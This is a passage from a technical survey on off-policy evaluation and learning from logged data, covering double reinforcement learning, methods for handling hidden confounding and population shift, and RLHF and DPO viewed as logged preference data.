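and without it, $\rho_t$ replaces $\bar\rho_t$ and the variance is conditional on the whole history. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and marginal ratios never exceed $C'$, the Markov bound is at most $C'R_{\max}^2T^2$. The other bound generally grows exponentially with the horizon, as long as the two policies keep differing and the outcomes stay uncertain. Researchers had seen this "curse of horizon" in particular estimators. Kallus and Uehara showed that it affects every regular estimator designed to work without the Markov property, even when the process happens to have that property.

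The polynomial bound depends on $C'$ staying moderate as the horizon grows. If the state includes a count of all past treatments, patients with a count of 19 at the start of week 20 are very rare in the log, and the marginal ratio is again about a million.

### The algorithm

Kallus and Uehara called their estimator double reinforcement learning, because it learns both value functions and ratios. It inserts estimates of them into the Markov influence function and uses cross-fitting:

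1. Divide the $n$ trajectories at random into $K$ folds, keeping each trajectory whole.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to estimate the value functions $\hat q_t$ and the marginal ratios $\hat{\bar\rho}_t$ at every step.
3. Compute $\hat v_t(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat q_t(s,a)$, and score each trajectory in the fold left out as
$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\hat{\bar\rho}_t\big(R_t-\hat q_t(S_t,A_t)\big)+\hat{\bar\rho}_{t-1}\,\hat v_t(S_t)\Big].$$
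4. Average the scores of all $n$ trajectories.

A simple way to estimate the value functions is to work backward from the last step. The analyst regresses the last reward on the last state and action, then averages the predictions over the target policy's actions to get $\hat v_T$. The analyst then regresses $R_{T-1}+\hat v_T(S_T)$ on the previous state and action, and continues in the same way back to the first step.

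The estimator reaches the Markov efficiency bound if both sets of estimates converge and the product of their errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, as in the single-decision case. Here $n$ is the number of trajectories, not steps, and the error products add up over the horizon, so an error product that is negligible for one decision could cause a bias a hundred times larger over a hundred steps.

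The estimator is also doubly robust, meaning it is consistent if either the marginal ratios or the value functions are correct at every step. But knowing the behaviour policy guarantees less than it does for a single decision, because the marginal ratio also depends on how often each policy visits each state, which the analyst still has to estimate. Jiang and Li's estimator instead uses the cumulative ratio, which is known exactly when the behaviour policy is known, so it is then consistent whatever value model is used.

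### Simulations with known answers

Kallus and Uehara first tested the method on a simulated Markov process with a horizon of 30, a single continuous state variable and two actions. The logging policy took one action about half the time, and the target policy took it about a fifth of the time. They used simple regression models and deliberately misspecified one by replacing the state with its square. The table shows the root mean squared errors across 50,000 simulated logs of 4,500 trajectories each.

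| Correct models | Cumulative weighting | Doubly robust, cumulative ratios | Direct method | Marginal weighting | Double reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20.2 | 6.6 | 0.43 | 21.5 | 0.43 |
| Ratios only | 20.2 | 34.4 | 10.8 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Value functions only | 20.2 | 6.6 | 0.43 | 53.5 | 0.44 |

When the value functions were right, double reinforcement learning did no better than the direct method. When they were wrong, it roughly halved the direct method's error, but its error was still about 13 times larger than with a correct value model. The errors in the middle row are uncertain, with a standard error of 2.0 on the figure of 5.5. The doubly robust estimator with cumulative ratios did worse in that row than weighting alone, as AIPW did in Kang and Schafer's simulation.

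They then used Mountain Car and Cliff Walking, in which an agent must cross a grid without stepping off its edge. They estimated the ratios and value functions with more flexible models and ran 1,000 replications. These are the root mean squared errors with 1,500 trajectories:

| Method | Cliff Walking | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative weighting | 7.64 | 3.41 |
| Marginal weighting | 5.55 | 3.40 |
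| Direct method | 1.01 | 3.30 |
| Doubly robust, cumulative ratios | 0.098 | 1.82 |
| Double reinforcement learning | 0.075 | 1.69 |

Here most of the improvement came from combining weights with a value model, and marginal ratios added little. The test was an easy case for cumulative ratios because both policies acted at random most of the time. The logged policy followed a learned strategy 20% of the time and the target policy 10% of the time, so no single-step ratio could exceed 1.125.

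### Processes without a fixed end

Some decision problems, such as managing a chronic illness, have no natural last step. Researchers then usually discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step and define the value as $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_\pi[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\cdots]$. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) derives the best possible accuracy for $N$ trajectories of length $T$ under three assumptions about the process.

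| Assumption | Best mean squared error shrinks like | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history may matter | $1/N$ | Cumulative ratios grow more slowly than $\gamma^{-t}$ |
| Markov, but the process may change over time | $1/N$ | Marginal ratios grow more slowly than $\gamma^{-t}$ |
| Markov, with the same process at every step | $1/(NT)$ | Bounded occupancy ratio, and trajectories that gradually forget their starting point |

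Discounting only partly offsets the growth of the ratios. In the coin-toss example, each extra week doubles the average squared cumulative ratio and multiplies the squared discount by $\gamma^2$. If $\gamma$ is above about 0.71, the sum of their products over all weeks is infinite, and without the Markov property no regular estimator's error can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

If the process is the same at every step, the gain is larger than a better constant. Every transition from one state to the next is then a fresh observation of the same process, so 1,000 patients followed for 100 weeks count as about 100,000 observations. Even one long trajectory can be enough. The efficient influence function for a single transition from $(S,A)$ to $S'$ is

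$$\omega(S,A)\big(R+\gamma\,v(S')-q(S,A)\big).$$

The occupancy ratio $\omega(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time the target policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, divided by that pair's share of the log. The value functions no longer need a time index. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) also combined a ratio of this kind with a value estimate into an estimator that is accurate if either one is.

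### Estimating marginal and occupancy ratios

The marginal ratio is the average cumulative ratio among cases with the same state and action, so the analyst can estimate it by regression. In the example, two-thirds of the patients who start week 2 well were treated. The treated patients have a cumulative ratio of 2 and the untreated have 0, so the average is 1.33, which is the correct ratio of 0.8 to 0.6. But after 20 steps, the regression averages a few values near a million with many zeros. This may be why marginal weighting did hardly better than cumulative weighting in the first simulation. Kallus and Uehara suggest a stepwise alternative, which multiplies the fitted state ratio from the previous step by the latest single-step ratio and regresses the result on the new state. This avoids the long product, but errors can still build up from step to step.

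Without a fixed end, analysts can use the fact that the occupancy ratio has to balance. If $X$ is a logged state and action, $X^+$ is the next state with an action drawn from the target policy, and $X_0$ is a starting state and action under that policy, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\omega(X)\{f(X)-\gamma f(X^+)\}\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[f(X_0)]$$

for every suitable function $f$. Minimax methods look for the ratio whose worst violation of this equation, over a chosen class of test functions, is as small as possible. They need neither the logging probabilities nor long products, but the test functions must be varied enough to expose every wrong candidate.

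Learning the value functions raises a similar difficulty. The usual method, fitted Q-evaluation, starts with a guess for $q$, computes $R+\gamma v(S')$ for each logged transition, regresses this on the state and action, and repeats. Its guarantees typically require Bellman completeness, meaning that applying this update to any function in the analyst's model class produces another function in the class. Containing the true value function is not enough, and enlarging the class may not help, because the updates of the added functions must also stay inside it.

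Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, proposed FORE, which learns the occupancy ratio without conditions such as Bellman completeness. The target policy's discounted occupancy is a mixture of the starting distribution, with weight $1-\gamma$, and the occupancy moved one step forward under that policy, with weight $\gamma$. FORE starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere. In each round, it moves the reweighted log one step forward under the target policy, mixes in the starting distribution, and fits a new ratio to the result.

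FORE measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Moving two distributions through the same transition cannot increase the divergence between them, and mixing both with the same starting distribution reduces it to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. The fitting step minimises the same divergence, so it does not undo this reduction. If the class of candidate ratios contains the true one, then with unlimited data the divergence after $K$ rounds is at most $\gamma^K$ times its starting value. Fitted Q-evaluation lacks this guarantee because its update is stable when averaged over the target policy's states, but its regression minimises error over the states in the log.

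Van der Laan and Kallus demonstrated the difference with a seven-state process adapted from a 1995 counterexample by Leemon Baird. The value model had one coefficient and could represent the true value function exactly, but each round of fitted Q-evaluation multiplied the coefficient's error by 2.103, which increased it about 1,700-fold after ten rounds. Weighting the regressions by the ratio from FORE reduced the multiplier to 0.801, so the error shrank toward zero.

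In a second test, with continuous states and 10,000 transitions, ordinary fitted Q-evaluation had a root mean squared error of about 41,800, compared with 0.052 for the weighted version. A minimax method for value functions did better, with an error of 0.025. When rewards were reweighted using ratios alone, FORE had an error of 0.428, between those of two minimax methods at 0.319 and 0.543, although its ratios were the most accurate of the three. Both tests used processes designed to make ordinary fitted Q-evaluation fail, so the results show that this failure is possible but don't show that it is common.

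FORE still needs coverage, meaning that the log must contain every state and action the target policy would reach. The class of ratios must also include a close approximation to the true ratio. For logs with gaps, van der Laan and Kallus developed a version that counts rewards only until the target policy first reaches a state and action outside the log. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value, much like assigning the worst outcome to untried actions in a single decision. Because the method must learn where coverage ends, it again needs a condition similar to completeness, this time for the classifier that marks the boundary.

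### Gradients for improving a policy

Exact search over decision trees is impractical when a policy is a neural network that acts at many steps. Analysts instead compute the gradient of the policy value with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ and adjust the parameters in that direction. The simplest gradient estimate from a log weights each reward by its cumulative ratio:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_tR_t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A_k\mid S_k).$$

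Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Statistically Efficient Off-Policy Policy Gradients*, showed that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the horizon. Their alternative amounts to differentiating the Markov score. Writing a dot for a derivative with respect to $\theta$, the gradient of the score is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\dot{\bar\rho}_t\,(R_t-q_t)-\bar\rho_t\,\dot q_t+\dot{\bar\rho}_{t-1}\,v_t+\bar\rho_{t-1}\,\dot v_t\Big].$$

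The analyst now has to estimate the marginal ratios, the value functions and the derivatives of both. The gradient estimate has the same doubly robust structure, so its error again depends on products of the errors in the ratios and value functions. But each update changes the target policy, so the analyst has to re-estimate all four sets of functions. The log may also cover the new policy less well than the old one.

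### When the state leaves out part of the past

The gain from marginal ratios depends on the recorded state containing everything about the past that matters for the future. Suppose a drug works only as a two-week course, so that 90% of patients who receive it in both weeks recover, compared with 50% of all others. Each week, the doctors toss a coin to decide whether a patient gets the drug. The recorded state contains only the patient's symptoms, which are the same for everyone at the start of week 2.

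| | Patients used | Weight | Estimated recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative ratio | Treated in both weeks (a quarter) | 4 | 0.90 |
| Marginal ratio | Treated in week 2 (half) | 2 | 0.70 |

The true value of treating everyone in both weeks is 0.90. The marginal ratio mixes patients who completed the course with patients who had only its second half. The value function also pools these two groups, whose average recovery rate after treatment in week 2 is 0.70. Double robustness doesn't correct the error, because both functions match the log's averages perfectly. The correction is therefore zero, and more data only narrows the confidence interval around 0.70. The doctors' randomisation is sound, and the log contains all the information needed for the right answer.

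Adding the previous week's treatment to the state would fix this example, because the marginal ratio for patients who completed the course would then be 4, the same as the cumulative ratio. In the 20-week example, if the state included the last five treatments, a patient treated in all five of those weeks and in the current one would have a ratio of $2^6=64$. Kallus and Uehara point out that when the state contains the entire history, the marginal and cumulative ratios are identical, and so are the efficiency bounds. The analyst therefore has to choose how much of the past to keep, since each added step reduces bias but rapidly increases variance.

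Unlike unconfoundedness, the Markov property has consequences that an analyst can check in the log. If it held here, the recovery rate among patients treated in week 2 would not depend on treatment in week 1, but it is 90% for one group and 50% for the other. Such checks work best for recent history, because few trajectories share the same long sequence of past actions, which makes an effect of that sequence hard to detect.

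Jiang and Li preferred not to rely on the Markov property for evaluation because "every assumption made in evaluation decreases the credibility of the value estimate." This is reasonable for a handful of decisions, where cumulative ratios are still usable. Over 20 coin tosses, however, avoiding the assumption leaves a standard error larger than the quantity being estimated. An analyst with a long horizon can at least compare the two doubly robust estimates over the first few steps, where both are fairly precise, and add more history to the state if they disagree. But if the doctors had based their choices on something the log never recorded, both estimates could be wrong by the same amount.

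## Unrecorded causes and changed populations

Suppose the doctors in the patient example judged how strong each severely ill patient was and treated strong patients more often, but didn't record their judgement. Suppose also that the drug does nothing for these patients, so 70% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones recover with or without it.

| | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
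|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 240 | 168 | 20 | 14 |
| Weak | 160 | 32 | 80 | 16 |
| All severe patients | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |

The log contains only the bottom row. Recovery is 50% among treated patients and 30% among untreated ones, so the doubly robust estimate of the drug's effect is 20 percentage points. With 500 severe patients, its standard error is about 5 points. With 50,000, it is about half a point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 19 to 21 points, which excludes the true effect of zero. A policy learner would treat every severe patient for no benefit.

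Better models cannot remove the bias caused by a hidden factor, so the analyst needs extra information, such as a source of random variation in treatment, a limit on the factor's influence, or indirect measurements of it.

### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that changes the chance of treatment, affects the outcome only through treatment, and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. Suppose the drug was in stock on a random half of days. Doctors treated 90% of severe patients on those days and 70% on the others, when they had to order it. The share of strong patients was the same on both kinds of day, and 46% of severe patients recovered on each. Dividing the difference in recovery rates (0) by the difference in treatment rates (0.2) gives the correct effect of zero.

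Athey and Wager build this idea into an effect score. Let $Z_i=1$ if the drug was in stock, let $z(x)$ be the probability of that for patients of type $x$, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the resulting increase in the chance of treatment, called the compliance score. The effect score is

$$\hat D_i=\hat\mu(X_i,1)-\hat\mu(X_i,0)+\frac{1}{\hat\Delta(X_i)}\,\frac{Z_i-\hat z(X_i)}{\hat z(X_i)\,(1-\hat z(X_i))}\,\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i,A_i)\big).$$

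Here $\hat\mu(x,a)$ estimates the average potential outcome, which an ordinary regression on treatment can no longer recover. If $\hat z$ and $\hat\Delta$ are correct, the score has the correct average for any outcome model. Policy search then works as before, and regret still shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$.

The instrument provides evidence only about patients whose treatment depends on it, here the 20% who receive the drug only when it is in stock. Athey and Wager therefore assume that, within each type, the average effect on these patients equals the average effect on everyone. If the drug raised recovery by 10 points for them and did nothing for the rest, the score would average 10 points, while the true average effect would be 2 points.

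An analyst can estimate $\Delta(x)$ from the log and check that recorded characteristics are similar when the drug was in stock and when it was not. The analyst cannot establish from the log that effects are equal, or that stock has no other link to recovery. For example, the drug may run out on days when the hospital is crowded and care is worse.

The estimate is also less precise. With the example's weights of $\pm10$ and 500 patients, the standard error is about 22 points instead of 5, so the analyst needs about 18 times as much data for the same precision. If stock changed the chance of treatment by only 2 points, the standard error would exceed 200 points. Athey and Wager's regret bound excludes such weak instruments because it requires bounded weights.

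In a clinical trial where some patients ignore their assignment, the random assignment can serve as the instrument. Athey and Wager suggest the simpler option of evaluating the assignment instead of the drug when future patients are likely to comply at similar rates.

### Limits on the hidden factor

Without an instrument, an analyst can ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the decision. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, limit how far the true propensity $e^*$, which may depend on the hidden factor, can differ from the propensity $e$ estimated from the log:

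$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{e^*/(1-e^*)}{e/(1-e)}\le\Gamma.$$

Setting $\Gamma=1$ means no hidden confounding, and $\Gamma=2$ lets the hidden factor double or halve the odds of treatment. For a given $\Gamma$, the weight on each outcome lies between $1+(1/e-1)/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma(1/e-1)$. For each policy, the analyst finds the weights in this range that make its gain over a baseline, such as current care, as small as possible. The analyst then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case gain.

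The table applies this limit to severe patients, with treating no one as the baseline. It also requires that the 400 treated patients and the 100 untreated ones each represent all 500.

| $\Gamma$ | Possible true propensities | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 to 0.86 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| 2 | 0.67 to 0.89 | −0.09 | +0.37 |
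| 3 | 0.57 to 0.92 | −0.24 | +0.43 |

The lowest possible effect reaches zero at $\Gamma\approx1.67$, when the true chance of treatment could be anywhere from 71% to 87%. The doctors' unrecorded judgement corresponds to $\Gamma=3$, so an analyst who allowed for that much confounding would leave severe patients untreated. If the log had been complete, leaving these patients untreated would have lowered their recovery rate by 20 percentage points.

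Kallus and Zhou prove that the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. The guarantee requires overlap, a baseline in the policy class, and true propensities within the assumed limit. More data reduces sampling error but does not narrow the range of possible effects.

An analyst cannot determine $\Gamma$ from the log either. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded characteristic in turn to see how much the odds of treatment change, then judging whether an unrecorded one could matter as much. They also recommend checking how a policy trained with one value of $\Gamma$ performs under others.

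One test of the method used hormone replacement therapy, which the Women's Health Initiative studied in parallel in an observational study and a randomised trial. In the observational study, the therapy appeared to reduce coronary heart disease by 40–50%. In the randomised trial, heart disease was more common among the women taking the therapy. A common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also had healthier habits that the observational study did not record.

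Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus an artificial bonus for treatment, which they varied. With bonuses between about 0.7 and 1, policies that ignored hidden causes did worse than treating no one, while the cautious policies did better for some values of $\Gamma$. With small bonuses, the cautious policies avoided harm but brought no improvement. With large bonuses, ordinary weighting did better because the cautious method kept defaulting to no treatment.

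*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives tighter limits for the same model. Kallus and Zhou's worst case can include weights that do not add up to the size of the population. At $\Gamma=1.5$, that worst case would lower the minimum effect for severe patients from about 5 points to 1. Hess and colleagues also correct for first-order errors in the estimated functions, as the doubly robust score does.

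In their simulation, they gave both cautious methods the correct $\Gamma$. The table shows the improvement over random treatment.

| True $\Gamma$ | Doubly robust, hidden factor ignored | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

With mild confounding, the new method achieved about 14% less improvement than the ordinary doubly robust method. With strong confounding, the ordinary method achieved almost no improvement.

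They also used a randomised stroke trial with four treatment options. To create hidden confounding, they removed 60% of untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleted the blood pressure column. Their method produced the best policy, at $\Gamma=24$. But they could identify that value only because they could use the trial data to measure how well each policy worked, which an analyst with ordinary records could not do.

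### Proxies for the hidden factor

Some records contain indirect measurements of a hidden factor, such as a patient's strength. Suppose a physiotherapist tested whether each severe patient could climb a flight of stairs, but the doctors never saw the result. The log also shows whether the patient walked into the consultation unaided, which influenced the doctors but is related to recovery only through strength.

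| Severe patients | Passed the stairs test | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, walked in | 75% | 55% |
| Treated, did not walk in | 65% | 45% |
| All treated | 70% | 50% |
| All untreated | 50% | 30% |
| Everyone | 66% | 46% |

Comparing patients with the same test result would not remove the bias, because some weak patients pass and some strong ones fail. Proximal causal inference uses both proxies. Among treated patients, those who walked in had pass and recovery rates that were both 10 points higher than those who did not, so the two rates rise one for one. Treated patients passed the test 4 points more often than severe patients overall, so 4 points of their recovery rate reflect their greater strength. Subtracting these points gives an estimated recovery rate of 46% if everyone received the drug. If the same relation holds among untreated patients, whose pass rate is 16 points below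 the overall rate, the recovery rate without the drug is $30+16=46\%$. The estimated effect is therefore zero, which is correct.

In general, the analyst needs a treatment proxy $Z$ (walking in) and an outcome proxy $W$ (the stairs test). An outcome bridge is a function $h$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[Y-h(W,A,X)\mid A,Z,X\big]=0.$$

For treated patients in the example, $h$ is 0.8 for those who passed the test and −0.2 for those who failed. A bridge value is therefore not a recovery rate, which cannot be negative. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026) explains that an analyst must average the bridge over $W$ to get the causal quantity and should choose treatments using that average.

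A treatment bridge $q(Z,A,X)$ takes the place of the inverse propensity. Its average among patients with a given $W$, $A$ and $X$ is $1/P(A\mid W,X)$. The doubly robust score becomes

$$\hat\Gamma_i=\sum_a\pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat h(W_i,a,X_i)+\pi(A_i\mid X_i)\,\hat q(Z_i,A_i,X_i)\big(Y_i-\hat h(W_i,A_i,X_i)\big),$$

which has the right average if either bridge is right and the proxies are valid.

*An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) sets out the conditions for valid proxies. $Z$ must be independent of the outcome, conditional on the hidden factor, the treatment and the recorded characteristics. $W$ must be independent of both $Z$ and the treatment, conditional on the hidden factor and the recorded characteristics. These conditions cannot be tested because they involve the hidden factor, but timing can make them more credible. In a study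 of air pollution and hospital admissions, for example, pollution measured after an admission may serve as $Z$ because it cannot have caused the admission.

The proxies must also carry enough information about the hidden factor, a requirement called completeness. In one version, the only function of the hidden factor that averages to zero at every value of $Z$ is the zero function. If the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the hidden factor, so yes/no proxies could not handle three levels of strength. In *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026), the outcome bridge relies on $Z$ being informative enough, and the treatment bridge relies on $W$ being informative enough.

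An analyst can check whether the two proxies are related among patients with the same treatment and characteristics. If they are unrelated, the method fails. A clear relation is encouraging, but it does not show how many levels the hidden factor has.

The method is also imprecise, because small errors in the data can produce large errors in a bridge. If half of the 400 treated patients walked in, each 10-point difference in the table has a standard error of about 5 points, so the estimated ratio could easily be half or twice the true one.

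*Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. It assumes that past decisions depended on a patient's true state, while the log contains only a noisy observation of it. If the target policy uses only the current observation, that observation can serve as $W$ and the previous one as $Z$. For a policy that uses several past observations, $Z$ must come from before all of them and may contain little information about the current state. Two separate measurements of the same state avoid this problem, provided the policy does not use the one serving as $Z$.

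When states and observations are categorical, it is sufficient that there are at least as many possible observations as states, that different mixtures of states produce different distributions of observations, and that the links between successive states lose no information. Bennett and Kallus's score works backwards from the last step, like Jiang and Li's, but uses bridges in place of value functions and importance ratios. It also multiplies the treatment bridges of all earlier steps, so large weights can build up over a long horizon. Their guarantee requires the products of errors in treatment bridges at different steps to be small, so accurate outcome bridges alone are not enough.

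Bennett and Kallus ran a simulation with three hidden states and three decisions, in which observations were correct 80% of the time. As the log grew, the proximal estimate approached the true value for all three target policies, while a method that treated observations as the true states stayed clearly biased for two of them. But the proximal estimate varied more from sample to sample, even when the observations were perfect.

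### A sound log and a different population

Even when a log records every common cause of actions and outcomes, estimates from it can be wrong if the new policy will serve different people. Suppose one rule gains 0.20 for severe patients and nothing for mild ones, while another gains 0.08 for both. If half the patients are severe, the first rule is better, with an average gain of 0.10. If only 30% are severe, its average gain falls to 0.06 and the second rule is better.

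Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, chooses the policy that does best in the least favourable nearby population:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{Q:\,D(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{X\sim Q}\big[(2\pi(X)-1)\,\tau(X)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the logged population, $\tau(x)$ is the average treatment effect for type $x$, and $D$ is a distance measure such as KL divergence. The radius $\rho$ limits how far the population may change. Another version considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the original. The learner replaces $\tau(X_i)$ with a doubly robust effect score and alternates between finding the worst population and improving the policy.

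The product of errors survives this change. If the errors of the outcome and propensity models shrink like $n^{-\beta}$ and $n^{-\gamma}$, even in the worst nearby population, the shortfall from the best achievable worst-case value is at most of order

$$n^{-(\beta+\gamma)}+\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of policy parameters. Protection against larger changes makes the second term bigger. With the KL divergence, its main part grows like $e^\rho$, and with subpopulations it grows like $1/\alpha$, so guarding against any 30% of the population roughly triples it.

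The populations in this objective differ only in their mix of characteristics, and the effect for each type of person stays fixed. A policy that treats exactly the types who benefit is therefore best in every population, so with unlimited data the robust method can choose differently from ordinary learning only if the policy class excludes that policy. Mandal also proves a faster rate when few people have effects close to zero, but that result assumes the class contains this policy, so robust and ordinary learning have the same target.

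Mandal's experiment tested a different kind of change, in which the treatment effects themselves changed. It used simulated data modelled on California's GAIN programme, with three counties for training the policy and three for testing it. Job training helped people with more education in the training counties and harmed them in the test counties. The subpopulation version still did better than ordinary policy learning in the training counties and in test counties such as Alameda and Butte. This is encouraging, but the theory does not explain it or guarantee similar results elsewhere.

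With a sample of people from the new population, an analyst can choose $\rho$ by comparing their characteristics with those in the log. Differences between existing sites can also guide the choice. Checking whether treatment effects have changed requires outcomes from the new population. If the population turns out to be the same, the robust choice has a lower average value than the ordinary one, by 0.02 in the example with two rules.

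Mandal's method also assumes that the log has no hidden confounding. In the example with strong and weak patients, the estimated effect for severe patients would stay at 20 points in every nearby population, because changing the share of severe patients does not correct that estimate. Mandal suggests combining the method with Kallus and Zhou's limits on the propensities, but leaves this to future work.

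## Human feedback on language models as logged data

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the text so far. To make models give answers people prefer, developers collect prompts, responses and human judgements of those responses. These records are another log of past decisions. They show how people judged one model's responses, and developers want to know how people would judge a different model's responses.

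### Training on comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. They then sample two responses to each prompt from this model and ask a person which is better.

To learn from these choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,a)$, and the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference in rewards:

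$$P(a_1\succ a_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

People choose a response 73% of the time if its reward is 1 higher than the alternative's, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher. The developers fit a reward model $\hat r$ by minimising

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x_i,a_i^+)-\hat r(x_i,a_i^-)\big),$$

where $a_i^+$ is the response the person chose and $a_i^-$ the one they rejected.

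In the last stage, the model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from the first stage, and the KL penalty keeps the new policy close to it, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate.

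This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and one has a reward that is 1 higher. With $\beta=0.5$, the best policy chooses it 88% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it almost never chooses the other.

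Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over all possible responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, avoids this by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the recorded choices by minimising

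$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i^+\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Each DPO training step makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, with the largest changes for pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training.

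The ratios in this loss represent the policy's implied reward. They resemble importance ratios but do not reweight the data. DPO therefore fits an outcome model to the logged responses, as RLHF does, without correcting for how those responses entered the log.

### Prompts as cases, responses as actions

The parts of preference data correspond to the parts of any other log.

| Log of decisions | Preference data |
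|---|---|
| Case | Prompt |
| Action | Response |
| Behaviour policy | Model that wrote the logged responses, often the reference policy |
| Target policy | Model under training or evaluation |
| Propensity | Product of the response's token probabilities |
| Outcome | A person's choice between two responses |
| Outcome model | Reward model |

In some ways preference data are better than hospital records. A developer who has the model and knows its sampling settings can calculate the probability of any response exactly. The model also drew its responses at random given the prompt, so no hidden factor influenced both the response and the person's judgement of it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that standard language models give every possible response a positive probability, so the minimum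 overlap condition holds. (Some sampling methods break it by discarding unlikely tokens.)

Other features of human feedback fit the logged-data framework less well. A comparison gives information only about the difference between two responses' rewards, because adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change anyone's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the data can be used to estimate how much better one policy is than another, but not the value of either one alone.

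The number of possible actions is also enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{940}$ possible responses of 200 tokens. Two logged responses to a prompt are informative about the rest only if the reward model generalises correctly from one text to another.

Finally, *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) notes that the behaviour policy is often unknown. A public dataset may mix responses from many models. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute reference policy on the preferred responses. The substitute gives DPO a sensible starting point, but it does not estimate the behaviour policy because its training data leave out the responses that people rejected.

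### Small differences per token, huge ratios per response

Even with exact probabilities, importance ratios for whole responses are hard to use. Suppose that in responses sampled from the target policy, the logarithm of the ratio averages 0.05 per token, so each token is typically about 5% more likely under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. Over 200 tokens the logarithms add up to 10, and the ratio for a typical response is $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. If both responses in a pair have this ratio, the weight for the pair is about 485 million.

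The loss of information follows from the same number. If $w$ is the response-level ratio, $e$ the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the target policy, then

$$\mathbb E_e[w^2]=\mathbb E_\pi[w]\;\ge\;e^{\,\mathbb E_\pi[\log w]}=e^{10}.$$

The efficiency bound multiplies the noise in outcomes by the squared ratio. If that noise is similar for all responses, an analyst needs at least 22,000 logged responses to average it out as well as one new response from the target policy would. Even with a perfect reward model, a log of 50,000 responses therefore does no better than about two new ones.

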